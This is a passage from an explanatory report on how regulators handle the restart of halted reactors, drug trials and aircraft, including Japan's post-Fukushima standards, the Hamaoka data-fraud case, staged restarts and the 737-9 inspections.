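Japan changed its safety standard while its reactors were shut, whereas the owners of Millstone and Davis-Besse had to bring their plants back to an existing one. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan had 54 reactors, and within 14 months none was producing power, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Most had suffered no accident. To return for good, each had to meet rules that a new regulator wrote in 2013, decades after engineers designed the oldest reactors.

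### Applying new rules to old reactors

Before the accident, Japanese regulators let each company decide how to prepare for severe accidents, such as a core meltdown. They also had no legal power to impose new requirements on plants they had already licensed. Parliament changed both in June 2012. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened that September, and its standards took effect on July 8, 2013. The NRA's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) uses the term "back-fit" for applying these standards to existing plants.

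This made restarting a reactor in Japan more like getting a first approval than restarting the 737 MAX or Fort Calhoun was. Most owners had no failure of their own to explain. They had to predict how hard the ground might shake and how high the sea might rise, then show that the plant would withstand both. The NRA can also use its back-fit power after a restart to make a running reactor meet later rules.

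### What the 2013 standards require

At Fukushima Daiichi the earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami then disabled the plant's own supply. Cooling stopped, the cores melted, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded. One event had defeated several layers of protection, so the NRA concentrated on preventing such shared failures and on limiting the damage if prevention failed.

Each owner must calculate a design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. The calculation includes a three-dimensional study of the ground beneath the site, because some underground structures amplify earthquake waves. The tsunami used in the design must exceed the largest ever recorded, and seawalls and watertight doors must keep working after an earthquake. Owners must also consider tornadoes, forest fires and any volcano within 160 kilometres.

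The requirements for backup power show how much the NRA added:

| Source | Before | From July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines from the grid | Two circuits, not necessarily independent | Two independent circuits |
| On-site alternating current | Two permanent generators | A third permanent unit, two mobile units and fuel for seven days as well |
| On-site direct current | One system lasting 30 minutes | The same system lasting 24 hours, plus one mobile and one permanent system, each lasting 24 hours |

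To prepare for severe accidents, owners need ways to lower the pressure inside a reactor so that mobile pumps can inject water. They also need filtered vents, which relieve pressure in the containment while trapping much of the radioactive material. Boiling water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, needed the vents immediately, while owners of pressurized water reactors, Japan's other type, had five years to install them.

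Apart from such specific items, the NRA set the results it wanted and let owners choose the means. It also adopted a safety goal that, excluding terrorist attacks, a reactor should release more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137 at most once in a million years of operation. No operating record could confirm that a reactor meets this goal, so the assessment depends on calculation.

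The NRA acknowledged that it had written the standards under tight time limits and would need to keep revising them. Critics thought it had moved too fast, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Formally OKs New Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2013).

### A separate deadline for terrorist attacks

The NRA let owners restart reactors before finishing one large item, a backup facility that could keep a reactor under control after an attack such as a deliberate aircraft crash. The facility has its own power, pumps and control room, and is at least 100 metres from the reactor building.

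Companies originally had until 2018 to build these facilities. Because the restart reviews were taking so long, the NRA instead gave each plant five years from the approval of its construction plan, according to an editorial in The Japan Times (2019). In April 2019 the companies asked for more time, and the five commissioners unanimously refused, the South China Morning Post reported. The NRA decided that any reactor without a finished facility by the deadline would have to shut down, even if it had already restarted.

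Despite the threat, only one of the 12 reactors with finished facilities by April 2026 had met its deadline, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases rule on n-plant antiterror facility deadline*. That month the NRA agreed to start counting the five years when a reactor enters commercial operation, though the change would not help reactors that had already missed their deadlines. NRA staff put the final wording to the commissioners in August, after receiving 152 public comments (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026).

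The argument for the change is reasonable, because under the old rule a company could use up most of its five years while its reactor sat idle for reasons outside its control. But the new rule allows every eligible reactor to run for a full five years without the facility, and the facility matters most when the reactor is running.

### From application to restart

An owner needs three approvals from the NRA. The first is for a change to the reactor's installation licence, which covers the basic design. The second covers the construction plan, including the detailed design, and the third covers the rules for operating the plant safely. The NRA used to take these in order, but in 2013 it told owners to apply for all three together so that it could review equipment and procedures side by side. It normally publishes a draft of its findings on the licence and takes comments for a month before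 deciding. Inspectors then check the plant before and after the reactor starts up, and the reactor may return to commercial operation only after these checks.

Kyushu Electric's Sendai 1, in the south-west, was the first reactor to complete these steps. The company applied on July 8, 2013, the day the standards took effect. The NRA approved the licence change, the step that gets most of the attention, on September 10, 2014, about halfway through the process. The reactor started up in August 2015 and returned to commercial operation on September 10, 2015. These dates come from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's list, *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), and the timeline in *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*.

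In practice, companies also wait for the consent of the host town and the prefecture, the surrounding region with its own elected governor, though the law does not require it. JAIF describes this consent as required for restart but not legally binding. The NRA approved the licence change for Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in July 2025, and the governor accepted the restart that December.

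In Japan a governor can delay a reactor's restart for years, whereas under the American procedure used at Fort Calhoun, a plant's neighbours could comment on the restart but could not stop it. The governor's power gives people near the plant real influence over the decision, and a governor can consider matters outside an engineering review, such as whether residents trust the company. But because the governor's approval is customary, the owner has no list of deficiencies to answer and no deadline for a decision. The FDA must give the sponsor of a halted drug trial both.

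### Courts that disagreed with the regulator

A judge can stop even a reactor that has both the NRA's approval and local consent. Kansai Electric restarted Takahama 3 in January 2016 and Takahama 4 in February, a year after the NRA had approved their licence changes. Later that year, a district court in neighbouring Shiga Prefecture granted residents an injunction against both reactors. A higher court eventually lifted it, and Takahama 4 returned to commercial operation in June 2017.

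An accident could have affected the residents, but they lived outside the prefecture that hosts the plant, so the restart had not required their own governor's consent. The court gave them a hearing before judges who had neither written nor applied the standards, much as the licensing board did for critics of Three Mile Island.

Judges have no engineers of their own to repeat the calculations, yet a district court can stop a reactor after a technical review lasting years. If a higher court later lifts the injunction, the owner has still lost the time. But if the residents were right about the danger, an injunction that had to wait for every appeal would leave them exposed to it in the meantime.

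In 2022, while the NRA was still reviewing the Tomari plant, the Sapporo District Court partly upheld a residents' lawsuit and issued an injunction against operation, according to UA.News' *Japan holds drills for an accident at the Tomari nuclear power plant*. In 2025 the NRA found that Unit 3 met the new standards. The appeal court plans to rule in January 2027, and the owner hopes to restart the reactor that year.

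### Tsuruga 2 and the fault that might be active

The NRA does not allow a reactor's most important safety buildings to stand on an exposed fault that could move in future, because it considers ground displacement too hard to predict for engineers to design around. Unlike a low seawall or a lack of generators, this is a problem the owner cannot fix, because it cannot move the reactor.

To apply this rule, geologists look for layers of ground about 120,000 to 130,000 years old. If those layers cross the fault without being broken or bent, the fault has probably not moved since they formed, and the owner can treat it as inactive. If the layers are missing or unclear, the owner must check for movement as far back as about 400,000 years ago. The NRA treats a fault as potentially active if the evidence cannot rule out recent movement.

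This puts the burden of proof on the owner. The NRA can refuse permission if the owner has not ruled out that a fault is active, without having to show that it is. Japan Atomic Power Company, which owns Tsuruga 2, applied to restart it in November 2015, and the NRA concluded that the company had not ruled out an active fault. The commissioners approved a draft finding against the reactor in August 2024 and formally refused permission on November 13, the first rejection under the 2013 standards.

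A rule like this will sometimes keep a safe reactor shut because erosion has removed the layers needed to show that it is safe. That is a heavy loss for the owner, but the opposite mistake could let a reactor run on ground that breaks beneath it, disabling the shutdown and cooling systems together. The refusal did not formally retire Tsuruga 2, which JAIF still counts among Japan's operable reactors.

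### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and the cost of waiting

TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, in Niigata Prefecture, had to satisfy the NRA about the company's conduct as well as the plant's design. The NRA approved the licence changes for Units 6 and 7 in December 2017. After security failures at the plant, it separately banned the plant from operating. An approved seawall or generator could not fix the problem, which was how TEPCO ran the site. The NRA lifted the ban before TEPCO loaded fuel into Unit 7, and the loading was finished in April 2024.

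TEPCO wanted to restart Unit 7 first and had completed its main equipment checks by June 2024. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the company was still waiting for local consent in February 2025. TEPCO missed the October 13, 2025 legal deadline for Unit 7's anti-terrorism facility and began removing the fuel eight days later. Niigata's governor approved the plant's restart in November. Local consent is a customary step, and the wait for it outlasted the legal deadline, although TEPCO could have avoided the problem by building the facility on time. In February 2026 the U.S. Energy Information Administration put Unit 7's restart at 2029 or 2030.

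Unit 6, which had a later deadline, restarted first. Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026) reported that it started up on January 21, 2026, and that commercial operation was expected by the end of February. Commercial operation did not begin until April 16, partly because TEPCO suspended the restart to investigate the generating equipment. Unit 6 was the first reactor TEPCO had restarted since the 2011 accident.

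Unit 6 is running without its anti-terrorism facility. JAIF reported that the new rule moved the deadline for the facility from September 2029 to April 2031. But in 2025 TEPCO had postponed completion to September 2031, so Unit 6 will miss the extended deadline too unless TEPCO speeds up the work.

### How Hamaoka's owner chose its earthquake data

The NRA reviews calculations that the applicant supplies. This went badly wrong at the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo. Scientists expect a very large earthquake on that coast, and the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, shut it at the government's request after the 2011 accident. The company applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved the company's estimate of ground motion at the site, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake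 Data* (2026).

Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. In fact, its employees had picked the wave they wanted and then selected the other 19 to make it look average, as Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explained.

Suppose that honest simulations would give an average strength of 100, but a company's analyst wants 80. The analyst can run many simulations and submit only 20 that average about 80. A reviewer who recalculates the average will find nothing wrong, because the fraud consists of leaving out the other results. To catch it, the reviewer would need to see a record of every simulation or run new ones. The regulator could also guard against it by fixing the conditions for all 20 simulations before the company saw any results. The late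 public draw of systems at Millstone likewise made it harder for the owner to prepare a favourable sample.

The NRA discovered the fraud through a whistleblower's tip in February 2025. Chubu then tried to hide the fraud, including by overwriting data, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. Chubu admitted the fabrication to the NRA that December. In January 2026 the NRA paused the review, planned on-site inspections and ordered the company to explain the cause. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said that unless the NRA rejected the application altogether, it would have to redo the review from scratch, including for data it had already approved (Associated Press, *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data*, 2026).

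Chubu also set up a committee of outside lawyers, which found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments of ground motion. The committee concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021, World Nuclear News reported. Top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the application team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The committee did not directly link the president or chairman to the manipulation, but both resigned.

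Chubu withdrew the applications on September 25, 2026. The NRA told Jiji that no company had previously withdrawn one because of misconduct. The NRA therefore did not have to decide what evidence it would accept from a company that had deceived it for years, but it may still have to, because Chubu intends to apply again. In November the industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations, and the company submitted a plan on November 26, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). Better management would make another fraud less likely, but the NRA would still need a way to check the new earthquake data without relying on Chubu's selection of it.

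### How many reactors have returned, and how long it took

The counts below start from JAIF's list of August 7, 2026 and take account of the Hamaoka withdrawal in September:

| Status | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
| Licence change approved, not restarted | 3 |
| Under review | 4 |
| Refused | 1 |
| No current application | 10 |
| Retired since March 2011 | 21 |

The first five rows add up to the 33 reactors that Japan still counts as operable. The NRA is also reviewing two more that are under construction. Owners retired some of the 21 instead of upgrading them. A restarted reactor may be shut for inspection or repair, and ABC News reported that only 11 were operating in mid-September.

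In June 2013, Claims Journal reported that the process would probably take several months. Based on JAIF's dates, the median time from application to approval of the licence change was about three and a half years for the 18 reactors approved so far. The quickest reviews, for Takahama 1 and 2, took 13 months, while Tomari 3's took 12 years. The median time from application to commercial operation was about five years for the 15 reactors that restarted.

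These medians leave out the reactors still waiting, so they make the process look faster than it has been. Tomari 1 and 2 have been under review since July 2013. The NRA approved 12 of the 13 successful pressurized water reactors in under four years, but none of the five boiling water reactors that quickly. The pressurized water reactors may have been approved faster because they had extra time to install filtered vents, but the sites also differed in earthquake and tsunami risk.

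## Returning to service in stages and under conditions

In a staged resumption, each step is allowed only after the one before it has gone well. In Japan, for example, a reactor that has started up must pass further checks before it returns to normal use. TEPCO started up the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor in January 2026 but did not begin commercial operation until April, partly because it had suspended the restart to investigate the generating equipment.

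A regulator may prefer stages to a single decision because some faults appear only when the reactor is running or the drug is in a patient. Stages let the regulator look for these faults while few people are at risk or the hazard is still small, whereas a full release would expose everyone at once. A stage helps only if it could reveal the fault and someone has the power to refuse the next step. It's also best to decide beforehand which results would stop the process, because people who want to continue can usually explain away a bad result.

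Regulators can also set conditions for something already back in use. Davis-Besse, for example, had to undergo yearly outside assessments. A partial clinical hold, which lets some of a sponsor's work proceed, can be used to stage a return or to set conditions.

### Raising a reactor's power in steps

Operators bring a reactor from cold to full power in stages. They pause at planned levels, known as hold points, and continue only after someone has reviewed the results and released the next stage. The levels vary between plants, but each stage adds a hazard that the previous one lacked.

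Before starting the chain reaction, workers heat the plant to its normal temperature and pressure and look for leaks, as they did at Fort Calhoun in October 2013. Operators then start the chain reaction at very low power and check whether the core responds to the control rods as the designers calculated. If it doesn't, they can find out why while the chain reaction is producing very little heat.

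At higher power there is enough steam to run the turbine, so operators can test it along with the pumps that return water to be heated again. They also compare readings from the detectors that measure the reactor's power with the heat the plant is producing. They must do this before full power because the automatic shutdown system relies on those detectors. Near full power, engineers look for vibration, unexpected temperatures and parts of the core running hotter than predicted. Some of these problems are hard to find on paper, as the broken pipe joint at Millstone showed.

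The plant's own managers usually release each hold point, although a regulator can reserve some of those decisions in an order, a letter or the licence. In the NRC's procedure for troubled plants, the agency makes its main decision before startup. Staff then follow a special inspection plan for the startup and consider whether they need inspectors there 24 hours a day. The panel can also recommend assigning the plant an extra inspector until it returns to ordinary oversight.

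After the restart, the panel issues an inspection plan for the next six months, even if it expects to finish sooner. The plan includes areas that the plant's routine performance data do not cover. At its quarterly reviews, the panel checks whether the repairs have kept the original problem from recurring and adjusts the amount of inspection.

### One patient at a time in the RP-A501 trial

Danon disease is a rare inherited disorder that weakens the heart and often kills male patients in adolescence or early adulthood. A heart transplant is the only established treatment for the heart failure. Rocket Pharmaceuticals, an American company, is testing RP-A501, a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a working copy of the missing gene into heart cells.

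In May 2025, a patient in the Phase 2 trial developed complications of capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from the blood vessels and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Rocket stopped dosing and told the FDA, which imposed a hold. The patient later developed an infection and died, according to Fierce Biotech's *Rocket launches from FDA hold*. Rocket suspected a drug that blocks C3, a protein in the immune system. It had added this C3 inhibitor to the trial to prevent another dangerous reaction to the virus, thrombotic microangiopathy, in which small blood clots damage the organs.

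The FDA lifted the hold that August, less than three months after imposing it, but at first allowed Rocket to treat only three more patients. Rocket Pharmaceuticals announced these terms:

- a dose of 3.8 × 10¹³ genome copies per kilogram of body weight, 43 percent below the previous 6.7 × 10¹³
- at least four weeks between one patient's infusion and the next
- no C3 inhibitor
- earlier use of a different immune drug, eculizumab, if a reaction seemed to be starting

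The gap between patients means that if the first has a severe reaction within four weeks, the other two need never receive the drug. It protects less against slower harms. In Intellia's nex-z trial, the severe liver reactions appeared about three to five weeks after dosing, so with a four-week gap, some could have appeared after the next patient was dosed. A sponsor choosing the gap therefore needs some idea of how quickly the harm appears, which is easier to estimate for a reaction it has already seen.

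Rocket had restarted dosing by May 2026. In August, it reported that it had treated all three patients and seen neither of the two reactions. It said it had lowered the dose because more of the virus shells in its current product contained the gene. The FDA reviewed the results once each patient had completed at least four weeks of follow-up. On September 15, Rocket Pharmaceuticals (2026) announced that the FDA had agreed to let dosing continue, with nine more patients to be treated. That was almost 13 months after the FDA lifted the hold, but the required gaps accounted for only eight weeks of that time.

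Rocket had changed the dose, the immune drugs and the eligibility rules all at once. This was sensible for the patients' safety, but even if results clearly improved, no one could tell which change had helped. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair had also questioned whether eculizumab would be enough to prevent the clotting reaction, and whether the lower dose would have a lasting effect in adults. Watching three patients for a few weeks could not answer either question. In October, Rocket itself called the safety observations preliminary.

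### What an uneventful stage proves

Three good results can prove little, as a short calculation shows. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. A single trial then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* trials go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is high, a long run without failure would be very lucky. Statisticians commonly set the limit at a 5 percent chance, which gives the equation

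(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The equation then becomes −*np* ≈ −3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a run with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the rate above which such a run would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
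|---|---|---|
| 3 patients | 100% | 63% |
| 300 flights | 1% | 0.99% |
| 30,000 flights | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The shortcut does not work for three patients, because *p* is no longer small. By the exact calculation, three uneventful infusions are compatible with a drug that seriously harms more than half the people who receive it. One of the six patients treated at RP-A501's original dose died. If the new protocol had done nothing to reduce a one-in-six risk of death, the chance that all three patients would survive would still have been 58 percent. Even if all 12 patients planned at the new dose avoid a serious reaction, the upper bound on the risk of one will be 22 percent.

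The 63 percent figure is based only on the uneventful stage. It leaves out the Phase 1 results, the laboratory data and the explanation of what may have gone wrong. Doctors have all of these, and nobody believes the risk is anywhere near 63 percent. The stage was useful mainly because it limited how many people would be hurt if the new protocol was wrong.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many trials. It would take three million flights without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million. A reactor restart is a single trial, so a smooth one proves almost nothing by this method. Engineers learn much more from measurements at each hold point, because these can show how far the plant is from trouble as well as whether it is already in trouble.

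The 3/*n* rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent.
- The risk is the same in each trial and will stay the same afterwards.
- Someone would notice every failure, including those that take time to appear.
- Nobody has left failures out of the count.

Independence is easy to misjudge. Suppose 10 airplanes make 30 flights each, and the danger is a part that the factory left out of some airplanes. As tests of the factory's work, the 300 flights are closer to 10 independent tests, for which the upper bound is 26 percent. Even that bound assumes 30 flights would be enough to expose a missing part.

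### Inspecting every 737-9

Regulators faced that kind of fault on January 5, 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a 737 MAX model. The new airplane was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). The next day the FAA grounded 171 airplanes with the same panels.

The FAA at first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that the agency approved a way for airlines to comply on January 8, but by the next day Boeing was revising its instructions in response to feedback. On January 12 the FAA (2024) asked for more data before it would approve any procedure. Airlines then inspected 40 of the grounded airplanes, and the agency reviewed the results.

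The FAA (2024) approved the final procedure on January 24, after a board of safety experts reviewed it. On each airplane, mechanics had to inspect specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both door plugs and dozens of related parts, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. An airplane that passed could fly again without waiting for the others. Australian Aviation's *FAA lifts MAX 9 ban but puts Boeing on notice* (2024) reported that Alaska planned its first flights for that Friday and United for Sunday, about three weeks after the accident.

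The earlier 737 MAX grounding lasted much longer because Boeing had to change the design. This time the FAA considered the design safe, so mechanics only had to confirm that each airplane matched it. The 40 early inspections tested the procedure. Because the FAA required every airplane to be inspected, it did not have to estimate from those 40 how many others had loose or missing bolts.

Inspecting the airplanes could not reveal how one had left the factory without its bolts, and accident investigators were still trying to find out when flights resumed. The FAA therefore let the existing airplanes return to service but limited how fast Boeing could build new ones.

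### The production cap and the certificates

The FAA limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, a type of limit that Reuters called unprecedented. It also refused to approve new production lines until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. The FAA audited Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, a major supplier, over six weeks and found that both had apparently broken quality-control rules many times. Boeing's problems involved manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. Boeing had 90 days to produce a plan for correcting them. Senior FAA officials then met the company every week to review its performance data.

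The agency also kept control of airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual airplanes are safe to operate. It had been issuing these itself for every new 737 MAX since the earlier grounding, a job that Boeing had previously done on its behalf. The FAA relaxed both restrictions in steps:

| Date | Monthly limit | Who issued certificates for new 737 MAX airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | FAA |
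| September 2025 | 38 | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks |
| May 2026 | 47, after an FAA review | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks |
| July 2026 | 47 | Boeing's authority restored |

The FAA (2025) limited the alternating arrangement to some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. It said sharing the work would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that Boeing regained its authority to certify new airplanes of both types after an eight-month review.

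Boeing's production steps resemble a reactor's hold points. A faster line gives mechanics less time and demands more of suppliers, so good work at 38 airplanes a month is limited evidence of good work at 47. Safety inspectors reviewed the production lines before the October increase, Yamat and Funk (2025) reported, and again before the next one. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reported that Boeing had also tested its system at the higher rate before the final review. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that by September 2026 Boeing was still struggling to hold that rate because wing production lagged. Although that was a supply problem, a stage should reveal this sort of strain before the next increase.

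### How conditions weaken

Many conditions eventually lapse, because a regulator that never withdrew its extra inspectors would soon have none left for the next troubled plant. But, as at Millstone, good behaviour under close watch is imperfect evidence of how an organisation will behave afterwards. Regulators can reduce this problem by withdrawing gradually, as the FAA did when it shared the job of issuing the certificates with Boeing for several months before handing it back.

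Commercial pressure also works against conditions. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* called faster output crucial for paying down Boeing's debt. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has told investors to expect the monthly rate to rise by five airplanes about every six months and eventually reach 63. With that timetable, a review that goes badly would be costly for the company and awkward for the regulator. Rocket faced a different pressure, because when the FAA lifted its hold the company did not seem to have enough cash to reach the trial's main results. Every delay between patients therefore mattered. It has since raised more, and Rocket Pharmaceuticals (2026) expects its money to last into the third quarter of 2028, just after those results are due.

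None of this shows that the FAA or FDA gave in. The FAA waited 21 months before raising the cap, and Ortberg acknowledged that Boeing's main 737 factory could not build 57 airplanes a month with its current safety and quality processes. But the FAA publicly explained the May 2026 increase by saying that inspectors had conducted "extensive reviews" and that Boeing would make the change safely. Outsiders cannot tell from this explanation what finding would have led the agency to refuse. Publishing the test for each stage in advance would make that clear.

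Conditions can also focus too narrowly on the last failure. Rocket's first three patients had to get through the weeks after treatment without the two reactions doctors already knew about, but a new gene therapy could cause other harms, or cause them later. The FAA's certificates are a more troubling example, because the agency was already issuing them itself for new 737 MAX airplanes when the Alaska Airlines plane left the factory, and its final check did not catch the four missing bolts. By then the cabin lining would have hidden the door plug's fittings. An inspector on the production line would have had a better chance of noticing, which is a good argument for the FAA's later decision to move its inspectors there.

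## Halts that ended in permanent retirement

A halt can also end with the owner giving up. Regulators seldom order this, and even Tsuruga 2, which Japan's regulator refused to let restart, is still not formally retired. The owner usually decides, as General Motors did with its Cruise robotaxis, for one or more of these reasons:

- The fix fails, and the owner has no better one.
- Proving that the product or plant is safe would cost more than it is worth.
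- The owner cannot find out when a decision will come, and cannot afford to keep waiting.

### JCAR015 and the wrong explanation for three deaths

JCAR015 was an experimental treatment for adults with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer, that had come back or resisted other drugs. Juno Therapeutics, an American company, took immune cells from each patient, altered them to attack the cancer and infused them back. Before the infusion, patients had chemotherapy to prepare the body for the new cells. At first they received one drug, cyclophosphamide. After Juno added a second, fludarabine, three patients died of swelling of the brain.

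On July 7, 2016, Juno announced that the FDA had put the trial on hold. The company blamed fludarabine, because the deaths had begun only after patients started receiving it, and proposed returning to cyclophosphamide alone. The FDA had lifted the hold by July 12, well within its 30-day deadline.

In November two more patients died of brain swelling, although neither had received fludarabine. The trial went back on hold, and on March 1, 2017 Juno ended the programme.

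Juno's later analysis found no single cause. The altered cells had multiplied very quickly in the patients who died. The company thought the patients' characteristics, the chemotherapy and differences in the cells might all have contributed. Fludarabine may well have added to the risk, but the treatment killed two more patients after Juno removed the drug.

The theory was plausible in July, but it relied on comparing small groups of patients before and after one change. If the treatment killed one patient in eight whichever chemotherapy preceded it, ten patients in a row would still survive about a quarter of the time, so a run of survivors before the change and several deaths after it could be due to chance. A trial of this size could not distinguish chance from Juno's explanation within a few days.

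Juno had an alternative treatment, JCAR017, which attacked the same target on cancer cells but used a more tightly controlled mix of immune cells. The FDA approved it for a type of lymphoma in 2021.

Testing of a drug can also end without anyone having decided that the drug is too dangerous. FDA regulations allow the agency to make an application inactive if every trial under it has been on hold for a year or more. The sponsor first gets 30 days to object. It can later propose a new plan to resume testing, which the FDA can put on hold again. After five years of inactivity, the FDA may terminate the application.

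### The Comet 1 and its successor

The de Havilland Comet 1, the first jet airliner in passenger service, returned to service before anyone knew what was wrong with it. One broke up near the Italian island of Elba on January 10, 1954, killing all 35 people on board, and the British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets. Engineers had little wreckage to examine, so they made dozens of changes to address every cause they thought likely. Passenger flights resumed on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 on board, and the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness a few days later.

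Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. The metal eventually cracked at the corner of a window because repeated stretching had weakened it. Wreckage recovered from the sea supported this explanation.

The Comet 1 never returned to airline service, even after the cause of its crashes was known, because its cabin structure was too weak. Boeing could correct the 737 MAX mostly with changes to software and wiring, but de Havilland needed a stronger fuselage. It built one for the Comet 4, which entered service in October 1958. By then the company had lost four years, and the Boeing 707 began carrying passengers the same month.

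### When proof costs more than the plant is worth

Northeast Utilities retired Millstone Unit 1 on economic grounds in July 1998, a month after the NRC's commissioners cleared the way for Unit 3 to restart. The company had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on Unit 3, so it knew what a restart involved. Unit 1 was the oldest and smallest of the three units, so it had less output and fewer licensed years to earn back the cost. A plant can also become uneconomic after a successful restart, as Fort Calhoun did.

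### Worn tubes at San Onofre

The owner of the San Onofre plant in southern California had a plan for restarting one reactor but could not tell when it would get an answer.

Southern California Edison had installed new steam generators in Units 2 and 3, which returned to full power in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils separate water outside them. The tube walls also keep radioactive material in the reactor's water from reaching the rest of the plant. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), each new generator had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than the old design, and held them in place differently. Edison nevertheless classed the generators as like-for-like replacements that did not require a licence amendment.

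On January 31, 2012, radiation alarms went off at Unit 3. Operators found a tube leaking about 82 gallons a day and shut the reactor down. Edison concluded that fast-moving steam had made poorly restrained tubes vibrate until they rubbed against each other. In each of Unit 3's two generators, more than 150 tubes showed this wear, and over 100 of those had lost at least 35 percent of their wall thickness, the point at which Edison had to plug a tube and stop using it. The company acknowledged that generators of this kind had never worn this way before.

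Unit 2, already shut for refuelling, had the same kind of wear on only two tubes. One of Edison's contractors blamed random vibration between tubes that were too close together. Other analyses for Edison assumed that the more destructive vibration seen in Unit 3 could also happen in Unit 2 at full power.

The NRC recorded in a confirmatory action letter of March 27, 2012, that neither reactor would restart until its staff had reviewed Edison's work and agreed. In October Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power. The destructive vibration begins only when steam passes the tubes above a certain speed, and a reactor makes less steam at lower power. Edison had also plugged about 3 percent of Unit 2's tubes, and it promised to shut the unit down for inspection within 150 days of operation.

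This was a sensible way to stage the return, but the first stage would also have tested whether Edison understood a problem that was new to the industry. If the company had misjudged the safe speed, it might not have found out until the tubes had worn further.

### The ruling that ended the restart

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had asked for a hearing in June 2012. It argued that the restart process was in effect a licence amendment, which would give the public a right to a hearing. Edison and the NRC's staff opposed the request. The commissioners referred the question to a licensing board like the one that had heard the Three Mile Island case. On May 13, 2013, the board ruled for Friends of the Earth. Meanwhile, NRC staff were managing Fort Calhoun's restart under the same kind of letter without such a hearing.

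Edison had applied in April for an amendment that would temporarily limit Unit 2 to 70 percent power. The NRC published the request with a proposed finding that the amendment involved no significant hazard. If the agency makes such a finding final, an amendment can take effect before any hearing. The board's ruling put this quicker route in doubt, and ten days later Friends of the Earth asked the NRC to combine the April request with the group's own case.

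Edison retired both reactors on June 7, 25 days after the ruling. *SONGS to retire, decommission* (Davis, 2013) reported that Ted Craver, who headed Edison's parent company, called the ruling the "definitive" event. Edison's announcement cited continuing uncertainty about when or if the plant might return (Southern California Edison, 2013). Nuclear Engineering International reported that approval for Unit 2 could have taken more than another year, and Edison considered it uneconomic to pay for long-term repairs without a restart.

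The retirement made the dispute moot. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), the commissioners set the board's ruling aside and took no position on whether it was correct. An owner planning a similar restart today therefore cannot be sure whether opponents have a right to a hearing.

### How a retired reactor can apply to return

The owner of a US reactor retires it by certifying to the NRC that the reactor has permanently stopped operating and that its fuel has been removed. Once the NRC records those certifications, the licence no longer allows the owner to load fuel or run the reactor.

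The current procedure for inspecting a plant whose owner changes its mind is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2562* (2025). It replaced an edition that took effect in July 2024, when the Palisades plant in Michigan was already preparing to return. The process has four main parts:

1. The owner asks for an exemption from the rule that bars it from loading fuel and operating. It also asks for any licence changes it needs.
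2. A panel of NRC managers from headquarters and the regional office draws up a list of issues to resolve before the plant returns to operating status.
3. Inspectors check samples of the restored equipment, staff training and safety programmes while other NRC staff review the licence requests.
4. The panel reports on whether the plant is ready. The Regional Administrator and the head of the NRC's reactor office decide whether the agency needs to act and, if it has authorised a restart, when ordinary oversight should resume.

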